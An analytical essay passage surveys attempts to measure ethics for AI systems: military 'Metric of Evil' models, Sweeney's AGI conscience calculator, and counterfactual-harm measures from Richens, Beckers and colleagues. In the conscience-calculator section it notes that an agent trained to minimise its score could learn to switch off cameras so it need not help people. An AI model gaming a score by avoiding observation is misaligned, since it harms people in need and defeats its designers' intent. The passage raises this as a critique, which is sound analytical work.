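One of the paper's scenarios, based on the dispute over Kashmir, shows the problem. Troops from a country called Purple have occupied a village in Green, and Green has two ways to drive them out. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties. An air strike on a base in Purple would cause 5,000 military casualties and no civilian ones, but would dangerously escalate a conflict between two nuclear powers. The designers class the assault as a violation of civilian non-maleficence and the air strike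 as a violation of proportionality. The fitted weights for those principles are 1.00 and 0.25. If each violation counts as 1 and the assault is action A, the result is −1.00 + 0.25 = −0.75. The printed rule would recommend the assault, which violates the more important principle. The designers' reading of their weights makes sense only if the rule is reversed, so the printed rule is probably a misprint and not a fault in the software.

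The older metric's ranking of the two actions in the same case depends on how it treats intention. With the 27 non-zero weights, and all casualties treated as deaths, the civilians killed in the ground assault contribute 0.30 × 700^0.85, or about 79. The soldiers killed by the air strike contribute 0.02 × 5,000^0.85, or about 28, so the air strike is less evil. But Green would intend the soldiers' deaths and only foresee the civilians'. If $m$ is again 0.5 for foreseen harm, the civilian figure falls to about 10, and the ground assault becomes less evil. With the three-consequence weights, the air strike is less evil either way, because soldiers' deaths have zero weight.

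### How well the successor matches people

Each of the six scenarios set one principle against another, and together they covered every pair. The team collected answers online from 141 people: 51 with military expertise, 35 with expertise in the humanities or related work, and 55 with neither. Respondents rated one action as clearly or somewhat preferable, or said that neither was. The team tried 625 combinations of weights and then about 100 small variations on the best one. The weights that best matched the experts' answers were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

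Every option violates just one principle, so the model always picks the option whose violated principle has the lower weight. Only the order of the weights affects the result, and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same six choices.

Reed and colleagues measure agreement with a statistic called gamma, the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. The share of judgments that agree is therefore (1 + gamma) / 2.

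| Compared with the experts | Gamma | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Ethical Violation model, fitted | −0.065 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted to the new scenarios | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Other experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
| New model, counting only harm to civilians | −0.378 | 31.1% |
| New model, with equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

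The experts agreed with one another only one percentage point more often than with random answers. With equal weights (last row), the model finds a tie in every scenario, so it agrees only with experts who answered "neither", which they did about 18% of the time. The fitted model's 46.8% agreement (first row) comes entirely from the other 82% of answers, in which the experts chose an action. In those answers, they chose the same action as the model about 57% of the time.

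The model agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, but a model fitted to the majority view would be expected to do that. If a group splits 57 to 43, the majority answer agrees with 57% of its members, while a member picked at random agrees, on average, with about 51%.

Reed and colleagues also fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios. They repeatedly split the experts into two random halves and measured agreement with one half, but they used these comparisons to choose the weights, which left no experts or scenarios for an independent test. In their significance tests, they counted 1,000 random splits of the same 86 experts as 1,000 separate observations, which makes the model's lead look more certain than it is.

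The paper also concludes that harm to civilians does not completely overshadow the other principles, but the scores do not establish this. The version that counts only civilian harm does badly because it gives both options the same score in the three scenarios where neither harms civilians. A lexicographic ordering, with civilians first and the other principles as tie-breakers, would produce the same six choices as the fitted model. To distinguish the two, the team would need a case that sets slight harm to civilians against a grave violation of another principle.

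The weights in the Metric of Evil depend heavily on the cases used to fit it. After refitting, civilian casualties accounted for 51% of its valuation. Destroyed utilities on the friendly side accounted for about 40%, although they had no weight in the better of the earlier fits.

### Whose morality the weights represent

Reed and Jones stress that the Metric of Evil is relative to a particular morality. Its purpose is to support American military operations, and its weights come from experts chosen for that purpose. A different society could recalibrate it, but the output ranks A as less evil than B without indicating that the ranking depends on these experts' judgments. Some of the experts struggled with the definition of evil as intentional or anticipatable harm, and a few substituted their own, so the weights may reflect different definitions of evil. Reed and colleagues add that someone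 could manipulate the weights of the newer model to justify a questionable action.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, derive weights from simulations instead. People approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the final options, while a formula sets the weights in between. In their example, an autonomous weapon operates in two types of scenario, which are scored on force protection (the military benefit of engaging) and proportionality, with higher scores being better. The first type averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. Three formulas weight force protection at 54%, 50% and 7%. The first type of scenario ranks higher under the first two formulas, and the second type ranks higher under the third.

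The third formula gives an attribute more weight the further its simulated pattern of variation is from an expert's guess. Proportionality gets 93% of the weight because the guess about it was less accurate, which has nothing to do with how much proportionality matters morally. To justify the first formula, Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should not have a high weight if its variance is similar for all courses of action, but the formula gives such attributes the highest weights. Even when people don't set the weights, someone has to choose the formula, and in this example that choice determines the ranking.

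The US Defense Department partly funded this work and continues to fund research on measuring machine ethics. Its research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts under a program called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military tasks and for how ready autonomous systems are to perform them. One contract went to researchers at Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

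### Verdicts without reasons

The Metric of Evil's verdicts come without reasons. Goodall (2014) also raises this objection in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. Reed and Jones expect some commanders to distrust such verdicts and others to trust them blindly. The Huntsville researchers had already seen users of decision-support software treat a simple green or red display as certain. The researchers declined to call the metric suitable for practical use.

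Reed and Jones think that the lack of reasons would matter less in a robot, which would comply with its program anyway, and that errors would matter more. The people who approve the robot would need a way to find those errors. They could at least split the total into its 27 parts to see which consequence decided the verdict. This would show them that the better fit penalises taking prisoners but does not penalise killing soldiers, though it would not explain why civilian deaths matter.

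The computer scientist Bruce McLaren instead built programs that give reasons but no verdicts. Truth-Teller compares two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons on each side. SIROCCO finds the principles in an engineering code of ethics that bear on a problem. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren argues that ethical theories are difficult to compute without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. Reed and Jones call the resulting choice McLaren's Tradeoff: a program must either oversimplify its inputs to deliver moral verdicts or supply only relevant information.

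They find that their own metric fits the pattern. They simplified when they chose 27 consequences, sorted treaty violations into major and minor ones, and gave every consequence a fixed weight whatever the context, though a count of the dead is not itself oversimplified. They make a similar case against MedEthEx, a medical program that learns from expert cases how to rank duties.

The trade-off is a generalisation from a few programs, and Reed and Jones know of no conclusive reason why the metric could not improve. The Relative Ethical Violation model shows one difficulty, though. Its inputs have more moral content than a casualty count, but somebody has to make much of the moral judgment before the model can use them, such as deciding that the air strike is disproportionate. Reed and Jones also suggest that the fair test may be whether a program does better than people, who have to simplify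 too.

### Anchoring the scale with paradigm cases

Both models only compare actions, so neither can show that a commander should reject both plans. Reed and Jones propose to fix this by adding paradigm cases, which are acts that experts agree are permissible or impermissible. Any action less evil than a paradigm permissible act would then be permissible, and any action at least as evil as a paradigm impermissible act would be impermissible. They cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, as evidence that such cases exist in medicine, and see no reason in principle why military ethics should lack them.

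The first part of the proposal resembles the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. That principle is plausible for options in the same situation, but the proposal applies it to acts in different situations, where it fails. The following scores count only civilian deaths and use the weights from the better fit, with $m = 1$ for intended deaths and $m = 0.5$ for foreseen deaths.

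| Act | Civilians killed | Evil |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a missile site that is about to kill 100,000 people, foreseeing civilian deaths | 100 | 1.13 |
| Shoot a civilian prisoner for amusement | 1 | 0.90 |
| Destroy a warehouse of no military value, foreseeing civilian deaths | 5 | 0.25 |

If there is no safer way to stop the missiles, the experts may accept attacking the missile site as a paradigm of a permissible act. The rule then also permits shooting the prisoner and destroying the warehouse, because both are less evil. If the experts instead use the shooting as a paradigm of an impermissible act, the rule forbids attacking the missile site. If they use both paradigms, the rule contradicts itself.

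Other values of $m$ could rank the shooting above the attack on the missile site, but no value would correct the ranking of the warehouse attack, which scores lower because it kills fewer people with the same degree of intention. The metric has no input for what an action achieves or whether a less harmful alternative exists, and these factors make the warehouse attack wrong.

The proposal works better if each paradigm applies only to plans with the same objective and the same alternatives. If experts agree that one way of destroying the missile site is permissible, a less evil way of destroying it should be permissible too. But the experts would have to make a new judgment for each mission, and one purpose of the metric was to avoid that work. Paradigm cases can also help without a single scale. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* describes comparing a dilemma with other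 cases while considering its context and details. Such a comparison could show that one attack stops the missiles and the other achieves nothing, but the commander would still have to make the final judgment.

The Relative Ethical Violation model has a natural anchor at zero, for an action that violates none of its principles. Two of its sources treat some of these principles as requirements. The Law of Armed Conflict demands both necessity and proportionality for every use of force, and the Catechism lists strict conditions for legitimate defence. If all four principles are requirements, both options in each of the six scenarios are impermissible, and the model only picks the less bad one. A commander would have to look for a third option. (One respondent remarked that much better options were often available.)

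As long as prospect of success has no weight, even a score of zero does not guarantee that an action is permissible. A hopeless attack that violates no other principle also scores zero, so a program that uses only the total would classify it as permissible. To catch it, the program would have to check the four violations separately before adding them up.

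## A proposed conscience calculator for advanced AI

The Metric of Evil covers only military actions. Sean Sweeney has tried to devise a measure for any decision an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might face, meaning an AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people. Sweeney, who trained as a ceramic engineering researcher, works on this independently and without pay, and posts his work on the discussion sites Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong (under the username sweenesm). His early posts describe an "ethics calculator", which adds up the good and bad each option would do. The later ones describe a "conscience calculator", which counts only wrongs and in which small wrongs never add up to a grave one.

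### Adding up value

*Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI* (online by 19 January 2024) proposes that an AGI should choose the option with the highest expected long-term value. Something has value if it supports life and experiences that people find positive. The AGI would list how each option builds or destroys value, estimate a weight for each effect, and compare the totals. Sweeney chose the weights by "feel". Pain counts at least 1,000 times as much as comparable pleasure. Rights violations also weigh heavily, so that an AGI would not commit them on a large scale for the greater good.

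By 12 March 2024, when *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to* appeared, the list had 55 entries, including a person's death, a plant's death and setting a good example. Arson combines at least four of them: damaging property, violating property rights, setting a bad example and going against one's conscience. Sweeney planned to try the calculator on many situations and adjust it whenever it recommended something "crazy", such as killing or imprisoning an ethnic group to prevent future conflicts, or having a self-driving car always sacrifice its passenger, even to save a pedestrian who jumps into traffic on purpose.

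Conscience was already on this list, but only as one entry in the sum. Enough value elsewhere could outweigh it.

### Why value was not enough

*Creating a Conscience Calculator to Guard Rail an AGI*, posted on 12 August 2024, explains the change of plan. Sweeney had earlier proposed that an AGI should look for high value when its options differ in the rights they violate, and otherwise do what its user prefers. But every option carries some small risk of violating someone's rights, so the options nearly always differ. Worse, if conscience has a finite weight, torturing one person would become right once it brought enough happy people into existence.

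Sweeney would also rather pinch any number of people lightly than let one person be killed, even if the pinches add up to a greater loss of value. The ethics calculator handled a similar case on the assumption that many of the people pinched would not want their pain counted against a life, so its answer depended on how many of them would agree. The conscience calculator gives the same verdict regardless of how many would agree.

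In the new plan, the AGI still pursues a goal, which could be to maximise value. It thinks of several ways to reach the goal, and the calculator scores the wrongs, or "conscience breaches", in each. If any path has no significant risk of a breach, the AGI takes such a path. Otherwise, it ranks the paths by their total scores and takes the one with the lowest total. Sweeney argues that people would find such an AGI easier to trust, because they trust those who consistently act within the bounds of conscience.

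The conscience weight of an act or omission is proportional to the pain that someone with an ideal conscience should feel about it. An ideal conscience, as Sweeney describes it, is accurate about cause and effect and centred on personal responsibility. It would not blame you for damage you had no part in. Sweeney assumes that an AGI will feel no pain, so it has to calculate the weight instead. Sweeney based the numbers on his or her own conscience, adjusted them for consistency, and intends them as a starting point. Hurka uses guilt as evidence of how serious a wrong is, whereas Sweeney defines the measure by the appropriate amount of guilt.

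### Two levels of breach

The August post sorts breaches into levels. Five breaches have negligible weight, such as not helping a distant person avoid minor pain. Level 0 has 47 entries and level 1 has 14.

| Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|
| Lying | Intentionally killing a human |
| Stealing | Torturing a human or an animal |
| Killing an animal | Putting a human's life at major risk against their will |
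| Putting a human's life at minor risk | Not saving someone in front of you, at minor cost to yourself |
| Not saving someone you do not directly experience | Causing human extinction |
| Not trying to reduce the risk of human extinction | Helping someone commit a level 1 breach |

The calculator orders breaches lexicographically on two levels. It uses weights to compare breaches on the same level, but no number of level 0 breaches can outweigh one at level 1. A lifetime of continuous lying is therefore ranked as less detrimental than one murder.

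The rule is strong because nobody can negotiate an exception to it. If a sale contract made an AGI its owner's property and the owner ordered it to kill someone, Sweeney would count disobedience as a kind of theft. Theft is only a level 0 breach, so the AGI would still refuse. The owner's order could justify only other level 0 breaches. This rigidity also makes mistakes at the top level dangerous. Sweeney concedes that an authoritarian government could place disobedience to the government at that level.

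Some entries look misplaced. Taken literally, the list makes it worse to let one nearby person drown than to let a million distant people die or to do nothing about a threat to the whole species. Sweeney defends the distinction between near and far by arguing that people trust someone who saves those in front of them, but that only supports giving nearby people more weight, not absolute priority.

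It would also give a learning agent a bad incentive. In September 2024 Sweeney defined direct experience to include live audio and video. An AGI that watches a drowning through a camera commits a level 1 breach if it could easily help and does not. If it had switched the camera off beforehand, its failure to help would be level 0. An agent trained to keep its score low could therefore learn to avoid observing people who need help.

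### The equation for rights violations

Weights within a level need formulas. Sweeney published one for the right to life in April 2024 and refined its use that December:

$$w = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1-hc}{1+9{,}999\,h}.$$

- $w$ is the conscience weight of violating a person's right to life. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1.
- $h$ is the fraction to which the person is already in harm's way. It is 1 for someone whom the danger will reach if nobody intervenes, and close to 0 for someone who would be very hard to put in danger.
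- $c$ is the person's culpability for being in harm's way, also from 0 to 1.

Sweeney first treated $w$ as a loss of value, which might vary with how common rights violations are in a society. As a conscience weight, $w$ does not depend on how common they are, because a murder should feel no less bad to the murderer when many other people are murderers.

People who endanger others lose some of their protection. Sweeney grades their blameworthiness from 0 to 7 and, for grades 4 and above, caps the weight using set values of $h$ and $c$. If a person's own $h$ and $c$ give a lower weight, the lower weight applies.

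| Person whom the AGI would kill | $h$ | $c$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely out of harm's way | 0 | any | 1,000,000 |
| Hard to put in harm's way, half culpable | 0.001 | 0.5 | about 91,000 |
| In the path of the danger, not culpable | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Recklessly endangering others (grade 5) | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 3 |
| Intending harm on the spur of the moment (grade 6) | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
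| Intending harm with premeditation (grade 7) | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.001 |

In one of Sweeney's dilemmas, a badly distracted driver pulls out fast from a parking spot, misses a red light and heads for a pedestrian who is crossing legally. An AI that is only a bystander can take control of the car remotely and steer it into a barrier, which would hurt the driver instead. Suppose that either crash would be fatal. The driver's blameworthiness is grade 5, so the weight of killing the driver is

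$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1-0.99\times0.98}{1+9{,}999\times0.99} = \frac{29{,}800}{9{,}900} \approx 3.01.$$

Letting the pedestrian die weighs 1, so the AI does not intervene. If four pedestrians are on the crossing, letting them die weighs 4, so the AI steers into the barrier. If the driver were trying to kill the pedestrian, the AI would intervene to save even one pedestrian.

The verdict depends heavily on the driver's grade. Using poorly maintained equipment is grade 4, while using "egregiously" poorly maintained equipment is grade 5. With Sweeney's sample values for a person who endangers others ($h=0.001$, $c=0.5$), the weight is about 91,000 at grade 4 and 3 at grade 5. The AI would therefore sacrifice a driver with egregiously poorly maintained brakes to save four people, but would let 90,000 people die rather than sacrifice a driver whose brakes were poorly maintained but not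 egregiously so.

When the grade is uncertain, Sweeney averages the weights by probability, which makes the jump matter more. If the AI is 99% sure that the driver belongs in grade 5 and assigns the other 1% to grade 4, the average is about 912, so the AI would let 900 people die.

Where a person is also counts for much more than whether they are at fault. Someone tied to a railway track by a stranger has one ten-thousandth of the protection of someone far from it, though blameless. Sweeney's reason is that people want some control over when they are in danger, and would build less and trust less if anyone might put them in danger for the greater good. In the ordinary trolley case, this gives a non-culpable person on the side track a weight of at least 100, so a bystander must not turn the trolley to save five. If the weight is exactly 100 and 101 people are on the main track, the bystander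 must turn it. Like any single score, this one makes turning the trolley optional only in an exact tie.

### Absolute priority under risk

Suppose an AGI has to fetch medicine. It can drive across town to buy some, with a one in a billion chance of killing a pedestrian, or it can steal some from next door and lie about it, with no risk to anyone's life. If any chance of a level 1 breach counts at level 1, it must steal and lie. In practice every option carries some chance of a level 1 breach, so the AGI would always pick the option with the smallest chance, and lying and stealing would matter only as tie-breakers.

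Sweeney sees the problem and limits absolute priority to "sure things". People accept some risk to others' lives when they drive, put up power lines or ship toxic chemicals by rail, so the calculator may weigh even the risk of a level 1 breach against benefits. The August post leaves open how likely a breach must be to count as a sure thing.

Any cut-off creates a problem when small risks are repeated. Suppose a risk to someone's life becomes major at 1%. An act with a 0.9% chance of killing someone is then a level 0 breach. A thousand such acts would almost certainly kill someone, yet together they would still rank below one act with a 1% chance. The AGI could score the whole series as one plan, but only if it knew in advance that it would repeat the act.

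For pain, Sweeney suggests splitting the weight between the levels according to one's confidence that the pain is severe enough for level 1. With 55% confidence, 55% of the weight goes to level 1 and 45% to level 0. This does not solve the problem of the boundary, because even with 1% confidence, 1% of the weight goes to level 1, where it outweighs every lie and theft on level 0. Rounding very small amounts down to zero, as *Absolutist AI* proposes for expected values, would prevent this but add another cut-off.

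In the December 2024 work, Sweeney finds it acceptable to kill an attacker in defence of someone else, as a last resort, if the attacker deliberately imposes more than about a one in 1,000 risk of death. As the risk falls below that, the attacker's rights gradually return. Risks to several people add up, so exposing a million people to a one in a billion chance of all dying together is enough, because the expected number of deaths is 0.001. This cut-off applies to comparisons between level 1 breaches, and does not settle how much lying a small risk of death can justify.

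In a comment about expected value in general, Sweeney gives a reason to ignore tiny probabilities: a person who will never live to make 10<sup>20</sup> bets should not take one that pays off once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. The argument is weaker for an AGI, because many copies of one program could together make a far larger number of risky decisions than any person does. A harm that is very unlikely over one person's lifetime may be almost certain across all the copies.

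### Objections from commenters

A commenter on the first post guessed that writing down a decent calculator of human values would take terabytes. The commenter thought a rough version might still be useful but would be prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. Sweeney proposes having a weaker AI make its own measurements and check the AGI's calculations, but admits that this "isn't bulletproof". The same commenter suggested checking the weights against the damages that civil courts award for different harms, which would be a real outside test. Sweeney had looked only at criminal sentences and did not expect the first version to match civil awards.

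Under the March update, another reader complained that the code consisted of suggestively named variables with nothing to connect them to reality. Sweeney replied that an AGI could make the connection itself, and that a consistent system of ethics worked out beforehand would save trouble. This leaves the hardest part to the machine, which has to observe a street and decide that $h$ is 0.99 before the driver equation can give an answer.

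In the longest exchange, which followed the August post, an anonymous commenter argued that an AI able to follow dozens of rules in ordinary language could just as well follow one, such as to act on the values people would endorse after long reflection. Sweeney answered that the calculator needs only a weak AI, which would identify the breaches in a plan, estimate the numbers and return a go or no-go verdict. Recognising theft is easier than working out what a wiser version of the user would want. The commenter granted that a simple classifier might be able to tell, for example, whether a plan directly kills someone, but pointed out that many entries are much harder. To tell whether a plan neglects a distant person's major emotional pain, the weak AI would have to reason about the plan's effects on the whole world. Sweeney's answer works for the simplest entries, so it supports a much shorter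 list.

### No test on an agent

Nobody appears to have tested either calculator on an agent. Sweeney posted Python code for the ethics calculator with input files for several trolley problems, but some of its formulas were placeholders, and the update included the warning "just don't trust the outputs". The conscience calculator is less complete, with formulas for violations of the rights to life, bodily integrity and property but only a level for most other breaches. Few readers have examined it, judging by the August post's scores of 1 on the Effective Altruism Forum and −2 on LessWrong.

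Sweeney suggests training neural networks to estimate the inputs, using tables of situations with their values for harm's way and culpability. The weights and levels would stay fixed unless a vetted person changed them. In comments from around early 2025, Sweeney still wanted extensive testing before anyone gave an AI an artificial conscience, and hoped to lock the conscience into the hardware so that users could not remove it.

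## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened

Sweeney's calculator gives people less protection the more danger they are already in, which roughly allows for what would have happened to them anyway. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) account for this exactly, by defining the harm of an action as the expected loss of utility compared with a default action. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected.

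### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Either way 80% survive, so an agent that compares only survival rates has no reason to prefer one treatment. They say doctors favour treatment 1 because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it.

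For an action $a$ with outcome $y$, and a default action $\bar a$, the harm is

$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,y^*)-U(a,y)\}.$$

- $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have had.
- The probability takes account of what did happen. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be someone who does not recover unaided, so the chance that this patient would have lived untreated is zero.
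- The maximum counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of recovering unaided, so treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

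Benefit is the mirror image of harm, and the two together account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and the default:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a].$$

Both treatments raise survival by 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make the agent harm-averse, Richens and colleagues have it maximise $U-\lambda h$ instead, where $\lambda$ is the degree of harm aversion. With any positive $\lambda$, the agent chooses treatment 1 over treatment 2. But if only treatment 2 is available, it scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ against 0.5 for doing nothing, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 3 would leave patients untreated, and 50% of them would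 die instead of 20%.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never takes the free $10, whatever the size of the penalty. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, because the penalty applies equally to losses the assistant causes and losses the market would have caused anyway. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone takes the $10 once $\lambda$ reaches about 12, and multiplies the investment by 20 at lower values.

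### What outcome data cannot reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for deaths after treatment 2 to an ordinary reward fails in general. Under mild conditions, for any reward that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, the environment can change so that an agent maximising that reward will do needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. For example, the patients who die after treatment 2 might now all be people who would have died anyway, while treatment 1 has started to kill some who would have recovered. If each treatment still saves 80%, the records of actions and outcomes look the same as before, so an agent that learned to prefer treatment 1 will go on preferring it.

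In the same example, trials of either treatment would find 50% survival without it and 80% with it, and those figures fit any harm from 0 to 20%. The agent also needs a causal model of who would have recovered, because no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that data can identify the expected loss only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's possible outcome. This holds even when nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A penalty for "died, but would have lived" depends on two outcomes jointly, so it does not meet this condition. When there are only two options, every loss that meets the condition ranks them just as some ordinary loss would.

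With three or more options, a learnable loss can do something new. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. The loss can penalize detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, because that penalty depends on only one unobserved outcome.

Richens and colleagues tried their measure on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model that predicts from trial data how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. With no drug as the default, the dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. At $\lambda=100$ the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum improvement, small gains in average improvement bring large increases in harm. One lower dose cuts the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%.

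These figures describe a fitted curve, and nobody has used them to treat patients. The model counts only symptom reduction as utility, so "harm" means improving less than one would have without the drug, and side effects do not count. The model also assumes that a patient who does unusually well at one dose would do unusually well at the others, which cannot be tested with data.

### Harm as causing a bad outcome

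Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 is the less harmful but measure harm differently. In place of a default action they use a default utility, a level of wellbeing that is normal or acceptable in the situation. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is

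$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome, $u(o')$ that of the alternative outcome, and $d$ the default utility. If several alternatives qualify, the one that gives the largest figure counts.

Suppose the customary tip on a $100 restaurant bill is $20, but Alice has only $5 in cash. Leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, and leaving $1 does $4 worth of harm. If Alice has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

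The two teams also disagree about causation. Richens and colleagues ask whether the bad outcome would have occurred without the action. This test goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob would have lost them anyway, so the test does not count Alice as the cause. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's theory of actual causation, which allows an analyst to hold some actual facts fixed. If the analyst holds fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs, Bob would still have them had Alice not acted, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out the causal path through Eve.

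On Halpern's theory, treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, because it kills the patient before the disease can. With a cure as the default, treatment 2 therefore harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 causes a death only when treatment 2 would have saved the patient, so it harms 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of patients. These two figures are much closer than the earlier 0% and 10%.

### Who sets the default

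Applied to the same model of the disease, the measures give these shares of patients harmed.

| Measure and default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Richens and colleagues, treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Beckers and colleagues, a cure | 46% | 16% | 20% |

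Making treatment 2 the default reverses the order of the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues object most to the first row, where a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that the measure would rank no treatment above treatment 2, against established medical practice. That follows for an agent that only minimises harm, but an agent that maximises $U-\lambda h$ would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

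Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default action, and consider this an advantage. They argue that a treatment's harmfulness, like its effectiveness, can only be judged against an alternative. If a doctor neglects a duty to give treatment 1 and the patient dies, the natural comparison is with treatment 1, so the neglect did harm. If a passer-by with no such duty does nothing, the natural comparison is with doing nothing, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. They add that choosing an action as the default does not make it innocent, since this only means it is no worse than itself. But in both cases somebody has to decide what the agent owes the patient before calculating harm, and an agent cannot learn this from the measure.

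A default utility does not remove the problem. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or, with a small probability $p$, kills the patient (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of $p$, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of $0.5p$. Surgery is then more harmful, even if the risk of death is one in a billion. Beckers and colleagues welcome this reversal because it fits the view that nobody should gamble when a good enough result is certain.

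Richens and colleagues reply with counterexamples. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same sum. If Bob's default is what he started with, he has not fallen below it, so the theft counts as harmless. In another case, an officer leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a different sharpshooter would have fired. If we hold fixed that this other sharpshooter never fired, the officer counts as a cause of the death, although the soldier would have died either way.

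The method of Richens and colleagues also requires the analyst to choose which causal paths to count. If Alice robs Bob of $1 and so prevents Eve from robbing him of $2, most people think Alice harmed him. If Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, many think she did not harm him. The two cases have the same causal structure, so to match these judgments Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect in the first and the total effect in the second. The analyst therefore has to judge whether the action was harmful before choosing the calculation.

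### Adding up harm across people

The obvious way to score a policy that affects many people is to add up the expected harm to each. Beckers and colleagues think this already improves on adding up utility. In their version of the transplant case, a hospital could save five patients with the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. Killing him would maximise total utility. They say that if the default is that everyone's health continues as it is, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

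The answer depends on treating the patients' approaching deaths as their default. If their default were survival, leaving Billy alone would harm all five, because they would end up below their default and the alternative would have saved them. In the two-treatment example, Beckers and colleagues made a cure the default for sick people because effective treatments existed. A transplant is also an effective treatment, but it is ruled out because it requires killing Billy, and the choice of default tacitly relies on that judgment.

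In other cases, they find that simple addition gives the wrong result. Suppose a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed. Yet most people drive at the limit and want a car that does the same, even when they know the figures.

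Beckers and colleagues therefore replace each probability with a weight, as some psychologists do to describe how people actually choose. If a tiny probability gets a weight of zero, driving at the limit counts as no harm and driving slowly counts as a harm of 0.1. This matches what people want, but that is a poor reason to build the car that way, because over a billion trips the higher speed would cause about 500 extra deaths that the weighting leaves out. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers must balance how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

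Beckers and colleagues use the same device on a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one in a million risk of death, since people will take that risk by driving to a pharmacy to cure a headache. But the same risk seems worse than one death if it comes from poisonous gas drifting over a city. Beckers and colleagues deny that these judgments form a circle. They argue that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the puzzle contains two different risks with the same probability.

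Total harm also doesn't reflect who is harmed. Two policies that each do 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000 have the same total, but most people would object more to one that harmed only members of a single poor minority than to one that harmed people at random. Beckers and colleagues add a fixed penalty to the total when the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. The designer has to supply the list, the margin and the penalty. Because the penalty is fixed, it doesn't increase when a policy overburdens more than one group. If every available policy incurs it, only total harm affects their ranking.

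### The dispute in precision medicine

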